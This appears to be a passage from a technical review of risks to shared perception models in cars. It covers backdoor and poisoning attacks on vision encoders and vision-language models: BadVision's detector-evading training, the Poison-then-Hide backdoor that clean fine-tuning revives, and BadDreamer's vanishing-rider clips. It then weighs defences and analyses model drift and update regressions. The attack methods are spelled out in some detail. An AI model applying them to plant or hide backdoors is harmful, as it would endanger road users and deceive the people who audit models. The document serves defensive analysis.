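Tampering at an early step can reach more products, but later training has more chances to erase it. Altering the weights in the final file affects only one fleet, but no further training follows that could remove the change before it reaches the cars.

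*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by whether they can reach the encoder, the fine-tuning data or both. A vendor who sells a model and a dataset together could plant the same backdoor in each, so a customer who cleaned only one might still end up with the backdoor. Several attackers could also target the same model without knowing of one another.

### Poor accuracy or a hidden trigger

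*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning among eight types of attack on vehicle vision, alongside model theft and inputs altered only at run time. An attacker who poisons training data may try to make the model perform badly, for example by mislabelling many of its images, or may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

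Zhang and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two conditions. F is the trained model, x an image, y its correct answer, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the answer the attacker wants:

P(F(x) = y) ≥ τ_ACC

P(F(T(x)) = t) ≥ τ_ASR, for images whose correct answer is not t

The model must stay accurate on ordinary images and give the attacker's answer on most images with the trigger. The attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

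A test on 100,000 images would easily reveal a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent, because it would produce 2,000 extra errors. The same test would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger occurs by chance in one image in a million. Even if the backdoor succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the trigger is present, the expected number of extra errors is only 0.09. A larger test of the same kind would hardly help, since the testers would have to know which trigger to put in the images.

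Poisoning that lowers accuracy can also escape notice if it affects only a rare class. If cyclists at night make up 0.1 per cent of the test images, a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy on those images lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 points.

### How one encoder passes on a backdoor

In 2022, Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong published BadEncoder, an attack on the pretrained encoder itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, count it among the pioneering attacks on encoders that learn from unlabelled images. The attacker takes a clean encoder and picks a target image and a trigger, such as a small white square. The attacker then trains the encoder further so that it gives any image containing the trigger features close to those of the target image.

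The victim's heads need no tampering. If f is the encoder and h is any head,

f(T(x)) ≈ f(x_target) implies h(f(T(x))) ≈ h(f(x_target))

Every head therefore tends to give the output it would give for the target image. If the target were an empty road, the detection head would report no vehicles and the segmentation head would mark clear asphalt. A monitor that compares the two outputs would find nothing wrong because they agree. In tests by Huang and colleagues, BadEncoder succeeded on 99.5 per cent of triggered images against a house-number classifier.

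An earlier attack on shared layers, Latent Backdoor (2019), relied on the victim leaving part of the encoder frozen. Its success rate fell from 99 per cent to zero when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Embodied AI* that the vulnerabilities of shared visual encoders propagate to all downstream systems. The Latent Backdoor result suggests that this claim is too broad, because propagation can depend on how the victim fine-tunes the encoder.

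### A frozen encoder

Developers often leave a public encoder frozen because training it is expensive and can spoil its features. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes BadVision, an attack designed for this case. The attacker needs the public encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, and doesn't have to know what the victim will build.

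The attack first searches for a faint noise pattern that moves the clean encoder's features towards those of the target image. No colour value changes by more than 8 on the scale of 255. Starting from such a pattern means that the encoder itself needs less alteration, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The attacker then keeps the pattern fixed and fine-tunes the encoder to reduce

L = L_e + λ₁ L_u + λ₂ L_f

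L_e falls as triggered images come to resemble the target, and L_u falls as ordinary images keep their original features. L_f falls as the encoder processes other noise patterns, of the kind a backdoor detector might use, the way the clean encoder would.

Liu and Zhang measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. With the CLIP encoder, triggered images had a similarity of about 0.85 to the target, compared with 0.29 for ordinary images in the clean encoder. Ordinary images still had a similarity of 0.95 to their original features. Across five collections of general images, language models connected to the altered encoders described the target instead of the real picture in 98 to 100 per cent of cases.

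The backdoor also worked without further training in a larger language model, LLaVA-13B, which received the same frozen encoder as the smaller version. A second product can therefore acquire a backdoor that nobody made for it.

Liu and Zhang did not test driving tasks, and their trigger would be awkward to use on a road because the noise covers the entire image and a printed object would fill only part of a camera's view. An attacker would probably have to alter the image data inside the car, and someone with that access could feed the car false images without a backdoor.

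### A backdoor that clean training switches on

Fine-tuning the whole encoder can activate a backdoor, even though it seems a safer choice. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, built one that starts to work only after the victim fine-tunes the whole encoder on entirely clean data.

The attacker must guess the victim's task well enough to collect a small set of similar images. The attacker uses these images to fine-tune several copies of the encoder, imitating what the victim will do, and searches for a trigger that works on the copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the encoder on the genuine task and the backdoor together, and suppresses the backdoor in a last round of training by pushing the score of some other answer above that of the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Finally, the attacker publishes the encoder.

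In a test with satellite photographs and a ResNet-50 encoder, the trigger worked on 0.01 per cent of images before the victim's fine-tuning and on 87 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 2 per cent, about what guessing among the 45 classes would achieve, to 93 per cent. A customer who tested the downloaded model on satellite images would have learned little from the trigger's failure, because the model could not yet do the task.

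Jin and colleagues attribute the revival to the joint training. The backdoor uses the same features as the genuine task, so clean training on that task does not overwrite it. In their experiments, encoders that had learned the task better before release tended to have a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54).

The highest success rate in any test was 97 per cent, but the attack depends heavily on how well the attacker guesses the victim's task. When the attacker and victim used different collections of satellite images, the trigger still switched 87 per cent of eligible images to the attacker's answer with ResNet-50, 49 per cent with CLIP and 40 per cent with DINOv2. A backdoor made for photographs of house numbers had a success rate of 45 per cent on that task, but only 0.04 per cent when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead.

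For a car, this suggests that a backdoor made for traffic signs would probably not work in a gaze estimator built on the same encoder. An attacker could therefore tamper with an encoder that every function uses without gaining control of every function. An attacker might plant a separate trigger for each task, but Jin and colleagues did not test this, and they used satellite, medical and general images.

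### The rider who vanishes

Two experiments used driving data. The more worrying one, *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), attacked a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It used VaViM, an open-source model that predicts the next frames of a front-camera video, and VaVAM, which plans the car's path from VaViM's internal features.

The attacker can add clips to VaViM's fine-tuning data but cannot change the planner or its training labels. Each poisoned clip has eight frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow into the first four frames. The last four are unaltered and show no rider. These clips train VaViM to predict that a yellow rider will soon disappear. None of the clips has a false label in the usual sense, because in video prediction the labels are the frames that come next.

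Shuai and colleagues then trained the planner on clean paths, keeping the poisoned VaViM beneath it frozen. The table shows the results, in per cent, for scenes where the rider was visible in all four frames and the car should have slowed or stopped.

| Poisoned share of clips | Rider missing from the forecast | Planned path continues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
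| 5 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

The planner apparently relied on the forecast. With 5 per cent poisoning, it continued in about 93 per cent of the cases in which the rider had vanished from the forecast (86.2 / 92.5). It also continued in about half of the cases in which the rider was still visible, compared with 6 per cent for the clean model. The internal features may therefore be corrupted even when the predicted pictures look right, although the figure of about half must come from only a handful of clips.

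Both poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on the usual measures of video quality and path accuracy. A company choosing among the three on those scores would have picked a poisoned model, though the higher scores don't mean that poisoning helped.

The backdoor was less selective than the attacker would want. A rider in blue set off the whole chain in 24.6 per cent of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. Careful tests with ordinary cyclists might therefore have exposed the backdoor, but it would also have endangered cyclists unconnected to the attack.

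The size of the test set is unclear. An appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5 per cent setting, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5 per cent. Most of the rates would fit a set of 80, which implies a standard error of about four points near the top of the range, small compared with the difference from the clean model. More importantly, no simulated or real car followed the planned paths, so the experiment does not show how often a car would have hit the rider.

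### Reflections that slow an answer

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to delay a model's answer without changing it. They used DriveLM, a collection of driving images with questions and answers. They overlaid a faint reflection, for instance of a bicycle, on some training images and placed a long irrelevant passage before the correct answer. The model learned to begin with the passage when an image contained such a reflection.

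With bicycle reflections and a model called LLaMA-Adapter, the attack's success rate rose from 2.87 per cent when 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned to 70.92 per cent when 20 per cent were. The general rise is more credible than the individual values, because at three of the four poisoning rates the published results for two different passages are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for separate training runs.

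In one comparison, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. If a car's computer produced 20 words a second, the extra words would take 2.6 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 72 metres in that time. The delay matters more for slower decisions, such as whether to enter a closed lane, than for emergency braking. Even the normal answer would take almost nine seconds, so no sensible design would make emergency braking wait for it.

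Liu and colleagues also found that a trigger learned from one camera could work in another. A reflection learned from the front camera succeeded in 43 per cent of cases there and in 37 per cent in the rear camera. Poisoned images from one camera can therefore affect the other cameras if the same model processes all their images.

### How much data an attacker needs

The four attacks differ most in what the attacker has to control.

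| Attack | Attacker controls | Share of the victim's data poisoned | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | The published encoder | None | 98–100% | General images |
| Poison-then-Hide | The published encoder | None | 87% in the main satellite test; up to 97% | General, satellite and medical images |
| BadDreamer | Some fine-tuning clips | 2.5% or 5% | 70.0% or 86.2%, forecast and path together | Driving |
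| Reflection triggers | Some fine-tuning images and their answers | 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% | 2.87%, 24–43%, 62.71% or 70.92% | Driving |

These success rates measure different outcomes, from a wrong caption to a dangerous path, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. But the poisoned share alone is a poor predictor of success, since 5 per cent was enough for one driving attack and almost useless for the other. A yellow rider in four successive frames is a much more distinct signal than a faint reflection. Shuai and colleagues also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with five for LLaMA-Adapter.

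Poisoning a given share of the data also takes more work when the training set is larger. BadDreamer's 5 per cent setting required 1,500 edited frames. In a training set of ten million clips, 5 per cent would be half a million clips, which an outsider could hardly supply unnoticed. None of these experiments tested whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more at that scale.

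None of these studies built two vehicle functions on one tampered encoder and triggered the backdoor in both. BadDreamer comes closest, because the false forecast also affected the planned path. The claim that one backdoor could affect lane centring, emergency braking and driver monitoring together is still an inference from how encoders work.

### When the fleet labels its own data

A carmaker with many connected cars can also produce its own training data. The cars upload short clips when something unusual happens, such as hard braking or a driver taking over. A large model at the company labels the clips. This model can be slower than the one in the car, and it can use later frames to work out what an earlier one showed. The company trains the next version of the car's software on these labels, then repeats the process.

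This loop can spread an error without an attacker. Suppose the labelling model mistakes an empty flatbed trailer for road surface. The drivable-space head learns that the trailer is road, the braking function learns that there is no obstacle, and the planner learns to drive on. Separate encoders would not prevent this, just as they would not remove the errors of AIDE's face detector.

The company's tests may then favour a version that repeats the mistake. If the labelling model also labels the test clips and is wrong on 2 per cent of those with trailers, a new version that copies every error scores 100 per cent on those clips, while one that recognises every trailer correctly scores 98. The company would need labels from another source, such as people or a laser scanner, to tell which version is better.

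The error can also stop cars from uploading the clips that would correct it. A car might upload a clip whenever its output differs from the label that the labelling model gave earlier for the same place. Once the car's model has trained on the wrong label, its output matches that label, so the car stops uploading clips of that place.

An outsider who wanted to exploit this loop would have to get clips selected, make the labelling model mislabel them, supply enough of them, and later show the trigger to other cars. Getting clips selected could be the easiest step. In an invented example, an outsider stages 100 odd scenes in front of passing cars. If the company keeps one clip in 100,000 at random, it will almost certainly keep none of them. But if the upload rule selects for this kind of oddity, all 100 may arrive and make up 5 per cent of a weekly batch of 2,000 unusual clips.

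The wrong label is much harder to obtain. The outsider normally cannot query the labelling model, and altered images often work poorly on an unknown model. A poster may cause errors in some frames but not others, and the labelling model can compare frames. To copy BadDreamer on a real street, someone would have to make a rider disappear between frames, perhaps with a projector or a large screen. A car's owner might try to forge uploads instead, but would first have to defeat the upload protections expected under cybersecurity regulation.

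An employee or labelling contractor faces none of these obstacles, because they can change the labels directly. Insiders therefore seem a more realistic threat to a fleet's own data than strangers at the roadside, and accidental labelling errors seem more likely than an attack by either.

### Which defence answers which attack

Data provenance is a record of where each clip, label and encoder came from and who has changed it. A digital signature can show that a downloaded encoder is the file its publisher released, which stops a third party from substituting an altered copy. Signatures also help against a contractor who changes labels after someone has approved them. They don't help if the publisher made the backdoor, or if a seller signs BadDreamer's edited clips as genuine. None of the experiments described here measured the effect of provenance. The records may be most useful after someone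 discovers a bad source, when a carmaker has to find out which functions and software versions were trained on it.

A customer can also inspect the encoder with a method such as DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the features of different images cluster together. An encoder with a backdoor tends to be unusually sensitive to such a pattern. DECREE reports the pattern's size as a share of the largest possible one, and a value below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. It detected BadEncoder in both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested. BadVision's values were 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders, because its training had included patterns of this kind.

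DECREE also missed Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues tried to remove that backdoor by deleting neurons in the fine-tuned model that stay inactive on clean images. This cut the trigger's success rate from 87 to 20 per cent, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. More training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the success rate to 48 per cent. Only CLIP-Inspector dealt with the backdoor well, flagging all five tampered models and cutting the success rate to about 2 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy, but it works only on CLIP.

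Trusted fine-tuning is meant for a customer who can rely on neither the encoder nor the data. Zhang and colleagues first tried six existing methods that look for poisoned images and remove them. They had poisoned 20 per cent of the images in one class of a general image collection. The trigger worked about 90 per cent of the time without a defence, and between 39 and 92 per cent of the time with one of the six methods. The method that reduced it to 39 per cent found 64 per cent of the poisoned images but also threw out 37 per cent of the clean ones.

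Zhang and colleagues' method, T-Core, looks for clean data instead. It picks a few images per class whose relation to the others stays stable from layer to layer, and gradually adds more that seem trustworthy. It then uses this set to choose which encoder channels to keep, and trains the final model from the trusted images and channels. They report that none of 14 existing defences matched T-Core on five image collections, including one of traffic signs.

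T-Core classifies whole images, so it is unknown whether it would help with lane positions or distances. It would probably also work poorly on the trailer in the earlier example. If nearly every trailer has the same wrong label, the wrong examples look consistent, and a method that selects consistent examples may keep them.

BackdoorIDS, a method by Huang and colleagues, checks each image while the model is in use. It divides the image into 256 patches, covers them one after another in random order, and runs up to about 190 of the partly covered copies through the encoder. The features of a clean image change gradually as more patches are covered. If the image contains a trigger, its features hardly change until enough of the trigger is covered, and then they change abruptly. BackdoorIDS flags the image if its features fall into more than one cluster.

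Across five tests, the detector caught between 83 and 97 per cent of images containing a trigger, including 97 per cent of those from BadVision, but it also flagged 17 to 28 per cent of clean images. On traffic signs, it reduced the success rate of an attack related to BadEncoder from 83 to 8 per cent. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 75 to 56 per cent, mainly because a rejected image counts as an error.

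At 30 frames a second, the 19 per cent false-alarm rate for traffic signs would mean almost six false alarms a second from one camera. If one frame in a million contained a trigger, there would be about 230,000 false alarms for every correct one. Huang and colleagues found that other settings can bring false alarms close to zero while still catching many triggers. Processing time is also a problem, because a car has several cameras and BackdoorIDS took about 0.03 seconds per image with small encoders and 0.2 seconds with CLIP, even on a powerful desktop graphics card.

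Nobody has tested this method on BadDreamer's rider. A cyclist who appears large in an ordinary image can also dominate its features, so the method might flag real cyclists as triggers. Another possible check is to compare VaViM's forecast with the frames that arrive moments later, which still show the rider. That would catch many false forecasts, but possibly only after the car had begun to follow the wrong path.

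A limit on response time would stop a reflection from delaying the car indefinitely. But the irrelevant passage comes before the answer, so the limit might cut off the answer, and the car would need another way to decide. Discarding a flagged image causes the same problem on a larger scale. If lane centring, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control all depend on one encoder, a false alarm would deprive all three of the current frame.

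## How does model drift spread through functions and fleets?

A shared perception model can also perform worse over time without any tampering. Its makers test it on images from certain roads, cameras and years, and the cars then drive for a decade while the roads and cameras change. The term "model drift" is slightly misleading, because the weights of an installed network stay fixed between updates. Unless the hardware fails, the same pixels produce the same output years later, so any change in performance comes from a change in the world, the sensors or the software version.

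### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Let x be an image, y the correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. The model's error rate is a sum over all possible images:

error = Σ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) describes which answer is correct for a given image. Either can change while the other stays the same.

New vehicle shapes change P(x). Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of familiar vehicles but 30 per cent of a new type of enclosed cargo bike. Once these bikes make up 2 per cent of traffic, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 30, or about 1.6 per cent, although the detector still misses only 1 per cent of familiar vehicles. Changed road markings can alter P(y|x). Suppose yellow lines have always marked the edge of the road, and the authorities begin to use them as temporary lane boundaries at road works. The lines look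 the same as before, but "road edge" is now the wrong label for those at road works.

In the cabin, sunglasses change P(x) because the camera records more faces with hidden eyes. A revised camera setup can change P(y|x). For example, if the carmaker moves the camera from the steering column to the mirror, a driver who looks straight into the lens is now looking at the mirror instead of the instruments.

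More training images of cargo bikes will probably fix the first problem. For the moved camera, adding new images alone can make the model worse, because similar pictures of a face now have two different labels. Deleting the old images would make the model worse in older cars. A better solution is to give the model the camera's position as an additional input, much as Ravi Kumar's distance model accounts for each camera's geometry. Similar pictures from different camera positions are then different inputs, so both labels can be right.

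### How far a change reaches

| Change | Cars affected | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Every car that installs it | Hours to weeks |
| New national rules for road markings | Every car in the country | Months, as crews repaint |
| Snow, fog or low sun | Cars in one region | Hours |
| New vehicle shape | Cars in the markets where it sells | Months to years |
| Revised camera | Cars built after the change | Permanent from the factory |
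| Sunglasses | Single cars, but many at once on a sunny evening | Seconds |
| Ageing lens or sensor | Single cars, the oldest first | Years |

Only a software update can change every car in the world within days. A snowstorm doesn't change the software, but it makes failures correlated within the region it hits. Failures in different regions remain largely unrelated.

Hardware differences divide a fleet less visibly. Cameras differ between cars because of vehicle class, available space, cost targets and new model generations, according to *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Removing a sensor altogether, as Tesla did with radar, is a more drastic hardware change.

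A revised camera affects only new cars at first. But the company will then collect more and more of its training images with the new camera, and a later version of the model may do worse on images from the old one. Updating older cars to that version would then make their perception worse, even though their cameras haven't changed.

### One change, uneven damage

As with adversarial inputs, the same shift in an encoder's features can ruin one output and leave another almost untouched.

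Sai Sidharth D (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Facial Action Unit Detection using Twin Cycle Autoencoders for Driver Monitoring*, trained one network to recognise several facial movements in infrared video of drivers and measured how sunglasses affected its F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections. When drivers wore sunglasses, the score for tightened eyelids fell from 66.9 to 39.2 and the score for a lowered brow fell from 68.2 to 41.5. The score for a dropped jaw, which can indicate a yawn, fell only from 70.6 to 67.9. A team that tested only yawn detection would therefore miss the much larger drops for the eyelids and brow.

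This is a single-author preprint with 45 participants in a driving simulator. The breakdown leaves out blinking and closed eyes, which probably matter most for detecting drowsiness. Glasses that leave the eyes visible seem to do much less harm. In *LISA* (2026), a gaze estimator's average error was 7.20 degrees for people with glasses, only 0.44 degrees more than for people without.

Weather can have similarly uneven effects on road perception, although the best measurements on a shared encoder come from everyday photographs. In *RobuMTL*, Shaffee and Reda (2026) digitally added rain, snow, fog, blur and noise to these photographs and compared networks that perform four tasks: segmenting scenes, segmenting human body parts, marking the most prominent object (saliency) and estimating which way surfaces face.

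MTLoRA, one of the shared-encoder networks, had a segmentation overlap of 40.6 per cent in rain combined with fog, compared with 52.7 to 57.5 per cent across the main test conditions, depending on the size of its added modules. Saliency hardly changed, at 57.9 per cent in rain and fog and 57.7 to 60.3 per cent in the main test. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) reports that tasks also degraded unevenly in a network with task modules on a large pretrained encoder. Under the strongest noise, a segmentation score fell by 23 per cent, from 75.98 to 58.75, while the error in surface direction doubled from 16.52 to 33.42.

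Separate encoders did not prevent such damage. In Shaffee and Reda's test with rain and fog, a network trained only to estimate surface direction had an error of 106 degrees, compared with 23 for MTLoRA. An error above 90 degrees is so large that something may have gone wrong in the experiment. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a single-task network performs better in bad weather.

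### Losses from a new place, a dark road or another camera

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) changed one driving condition at a time in VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from recorded drives. Their networks controlled steering and throttle directly from camera images. Moving from country roads to a city reduced performance by about 31 per cent, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals or other road users reduced it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7 per cent.

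Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. A company therefore can't estimate performance on a snowy night by adding the separate losses from snow and darkness. After three simultaneous changes, every network without a large pretrained encoder succeeded less than half the time.

A good shared base may reduce these losses. Mallak and Maalouf also trained small networks on features from large, frozen, general-purpose encoders. These networks succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57 per cent for the best network without such an encoder. But they were slower. The network without an encoder took about 17 milliseconds per image, the one with DINO features about 40, and the most accurate one, with BLIP-2 features, almost 2.4 seconds, which is far too slow to steer a car. Each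 network had only one task, so the experiment does not show whether several heads sharing one frozen encoder would all benefit.

Camera changes produced the largest losses. Bader and colleagues rendered identical scenes in the CARLA simulator through 14 camera arrangements and trained four vehicle detectors on one arrangement at a time. Because traffic, light and weather were the same, any difference in performance came from the cameras' positions, angles, fields of view or number. Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view was outside the range in their training data.

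A detector trained on a mixture of six camera arrangements still scored 38, 71 and 48 per cent lower on three new arrangements than detectors trained for those cameras. However, all the detectors were weak. Even on the cameras it was trained for, the best averaged only 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on at most 40 minutes of simulated driving. A production model trained on far more data might handle new arrangements better.

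Bader and colleagues also combined the differences between two camera arrangements into one distance, which engineers can calculate before a new car has driven. This distance ranked the difficulty of unfamiliar camera changes fairly well for three detectors, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, but it was almost useless for the fourth (0.10). They conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight in their formula. But the formula uses raw differences in position and field of view, so the size of each weight depends on the units. When they left out field of view, the correlation for two of the detectors fell from above 0.7 to 0.33, which suggests that field of view matters more than its small weight implies.

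*CoIn3D* (2026) reports a similar collapse on real recordings. The detector BEVDepth fell to nearly zero average precision when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo's public dataset, or the reverse. The datasets differ in their cities and traffic as well as their cameras. However, a method that explicitly accounted for the cameras raised a broader detection score from 0.178 to 0.513 in one direction and from 0.133 to 0.481 in the other, so the camera differences probably caused much of the loss.

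None of these driving experiments measured several heads on one encoder. *AurigaNet* (2026) provides the closest evidence, in example pictures that compare its network with YOLOP. Both networks detect vehicles, lanes and drivable road together. In one night scene, YOLOP located a vehicle inaccurately and traced the lanes poorly. In another, it mistook tunnel walls for lane lines. These examples show that two outputs can go wrong in the same image, but YOLOP also made mistakes by day, and a few pictures can't show how often this happens.

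*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu et al., 2022) presents a synthetic driving dataset with labels for several perception tasks. The dataset varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density, either in steps or gradually. A carmaker could use it to measure how drift spreads across functions by plotting the errors of each head of a shared model against the same increase in fog.

### Driver monitoring in another cabin

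The losses in driver monitoring can be just as large. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) trained six small networks to distinguish open from closed eyes in infrared images. The networks' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were between 0.957 and 0.979 on new people from the same dataset, but between 0.207 and 0.777 on RT-BENE, a collection of eye images from more natural settings. The worst network, ShuffleNetV2, classified 81 per cent of the open-eye frames in RT-BENE as blinks.

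Part of this loss comes from a change in P(y|x). The training labels marked closed eyes, while RT-BENE's marked blinks, and a half-closed eye may count as one but not the other. Colour also contributed, since converting the RT-BENE images to grey raised the score of another network, MobileNetV3, from 0.55 to 0.78 without retraining.

When Florez-Zela trained ShuffleNetV2 on images from RT-BENE instead, the share of open eyes it classified as blinks fell by 70 percentage points, but the share of real blinks it missed rose by 11 points. The average score rose by 0.48, so someone who looked only at the average would not notice that the model missed more blinks.

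Image noise, which can increase as a sensor ages or the cabin gets darker, had opposite effects on different networks. With mild noise, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as closed. With moderate noise, EfficientFormer classified nearly every eye as open. In a car, the first two would cause constant false alarms, which the driver would soon notice, but EfficientFormer might fail to trigger an alarm while the driver slept.

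Moving the camera can also reduce accuracy inside the cabin. *Multi-modal Video Representation Alignment for Robust Self-supervised Driver Distraction Detection* (2026) describes networks trained on one infrared camera and tested on other views of the same cabin. A standard version worked reasonably well from nearby angles but had trouble with views from the ceiling and steering wheel. For gaze direction, *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) found that conventional networks were much less accurate on a second dataset, and lists cameras, lighting and people as things that vary in real use.

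### An update that fixes more than it breaks

Companies respond to drift by retraining, which introduces further changes. Suppose engineers retrain a shared encoder to improve gaze estimation but leave the lane head unchanged. In a simplified example, the lane head reports a marking when 2f₁ − f₂ is greater than 1, where f₁ and f₂ are two features. The old encoder represents a marking as (1, 0), which gives 2. If the new encoder represents it as (0, 1), the result is −1, and the lane head no longer reports the marking. The features still contain the information, but the old head uses them incorrectly.

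Retraining the lane head together with the encoder fixes this, but the result is a new lane detector with errors of its own. In an invented test on a million frames, the error rate falls from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 974,000 | 6,000 | 980,000 |
| Old version wrong | 11,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 985,000 | 15,000 | 1,000,000 |

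The new version corrects 1.1 per cent of frames and breaks 0.6 per cent. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flips" for regressions like the 6,000 newly wrong frames, and "positive flips" for cases like the 11,000 newly right ones. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of negative flips) / N

Here N is the number of test cases. The change in the error rate equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, in this case 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5 percentage points. The two error rates alone give only that difference. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent could involve no regressions, or 15,000 if the new version corrects every old error and all its own errors are new.

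At 30 frames a second, 6,000 frames are 200 seconds of video. They may be harmless flickers if they are scattered, but if they all show the entrance to one type of tunnel, every updated car may now lose its lane there. Drivers who have used the function on the same commute for a year also have good reason to trust it, even in places where the update has just made it worse.

Retraining a shared encoder can cause regressions in several functions. If lane detection and gaze estimation each make new errors in 0.6 per cent of situations, those errors will coincide in about 36 situations per million if they are independent, and in 6,000 per million if they occur in the same situations.

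### Ways to limit regressions

A common approach is to make the new model imitate the old one where the old one was right. In focal distillation, the method of *Positive-Congruent Training*, the training loss has an additional term:

L = L_task + λ Σ c_i · D(new(x_i), old(x_i))

D measures how far the two models' outputs differ on image x_i, and c_i is larger for images the old model got right. A high λ preserves more of the old successes but can also make old mistakes harder to correct. The method also needs current labels. If yellow lines now mean something different, imitating the old lane detector at road works would preserve the behaviour the engineers want to change.

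*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes a method that works on the weights:

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

With α = 0.5, a parameter that moved from 0.40 to 0.60 ends up at 0.50. The car still runs only one network, so this requires no extra computing time. *FlipGuard* (2024) summarises several alternatives for language tasks. One, called "gated fusion", mixes the predictions of the old and new models. In another, the old model selects among answers generated by the new one. Both require the old model to keep running, which removes much of the saving that made a shared model attractive for a car.

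Adding a new category can also cause regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that more classes leave less room between neighbouring ones. For example, a detector might score an image of a cyclist 2.0 for "cyclist" and 1.0 for "pedestrian". If engineers add "cargo bike" to cover new vehicles on the road, and this class scores 2.1 on the same image, the detector will mislabel a cyclist it previously classified correctly.

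An update can also weaken a model's resistance to attack without changing its ordinary accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. For example, a car's model trained to resist a known adversarial road poster could become vulnerable to it again after an unrelated update, and a test on unaltered images would not reveal this.

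Most of this research concerns classification, where an answer is either right or wrong. Lane positions and distances are numbers, so engineers have to first decide how much worse an estimate must be to count as a regression.

### Changing one function and leaving the others alone

Freezing the encoder and retraining only one head is still the safest way to protect the other functions, although it limits that head to the existing features. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) found that a frozen encoder limited what the model could learn from additional data. Retraining the encoder worked better, as long as a penalty kept it close to its earlier state.

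Retraining the encoder and all the heads gives engineers the most freedom, but they need suitable training data for every function and must retest each one. The table gives a rough idea of the drawbacks, using Shaffee and Reda's results for networks trained on photographs with and without simulated bad weather. The accuracy column shows the average difference from four separate networks trained on the same data.

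| Method | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 0 | 112.6 | 65 |
| Shared encoder, everything retrained | −2.6% | 29.5 | 84 |
| Shared encoder, only heads retrained | −13.3% | 29.5 | 84 |
| MTLoRA, smallest modules | −4.5% | 30.9 | 43 |
| RobuMTL+, modules chosen by weather | +2.8% | 30.9 | 57 |

Retraining only the heads is better suited to updates than its poor results in the table suggest. Adding bad-weather images to the training data raised the segmentation overlap by 5.9 points when only the heads were retrained and by 6.0 points when the whole model was. Most of the gap between the two methods existed before the weather images were added. A company that starts from an encoder already trained for its own tasks might therefore lose much less by freezing it.

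MTLoRA and RobuMTL+ use low-rank adapters, small modules that modify a frozen layer. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and the engineers train only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to W. If W is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together contain 65,536, or 1.6 per cent as many.

An adapter leaves other functions unchanged only if they do not use it. RobuMTL+ chooses its adapters by weather and applies them to the encoder that all four heads share, so a new rain adapter would change every output in rain. Shaffee and Reda also found that training on noise or blur alone worsened the estimates of surface direction. To change only one function, a designer has to give it its own adapter and leave the path to the other heads unmodified.

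LinkedIn uses this arrangement for a language model that extracts information from job advertisements. *Unified Semantic Modeling Framework for Large-Scale Job Understanding at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that separate adapters on a frozen base prevented regressions when the company added tasks, while joint retraining was expensive and made the tasks interfere with one another. Evidence from a production car would be much more persuasive, but the mechanism does not depend on whether the input is text or images.

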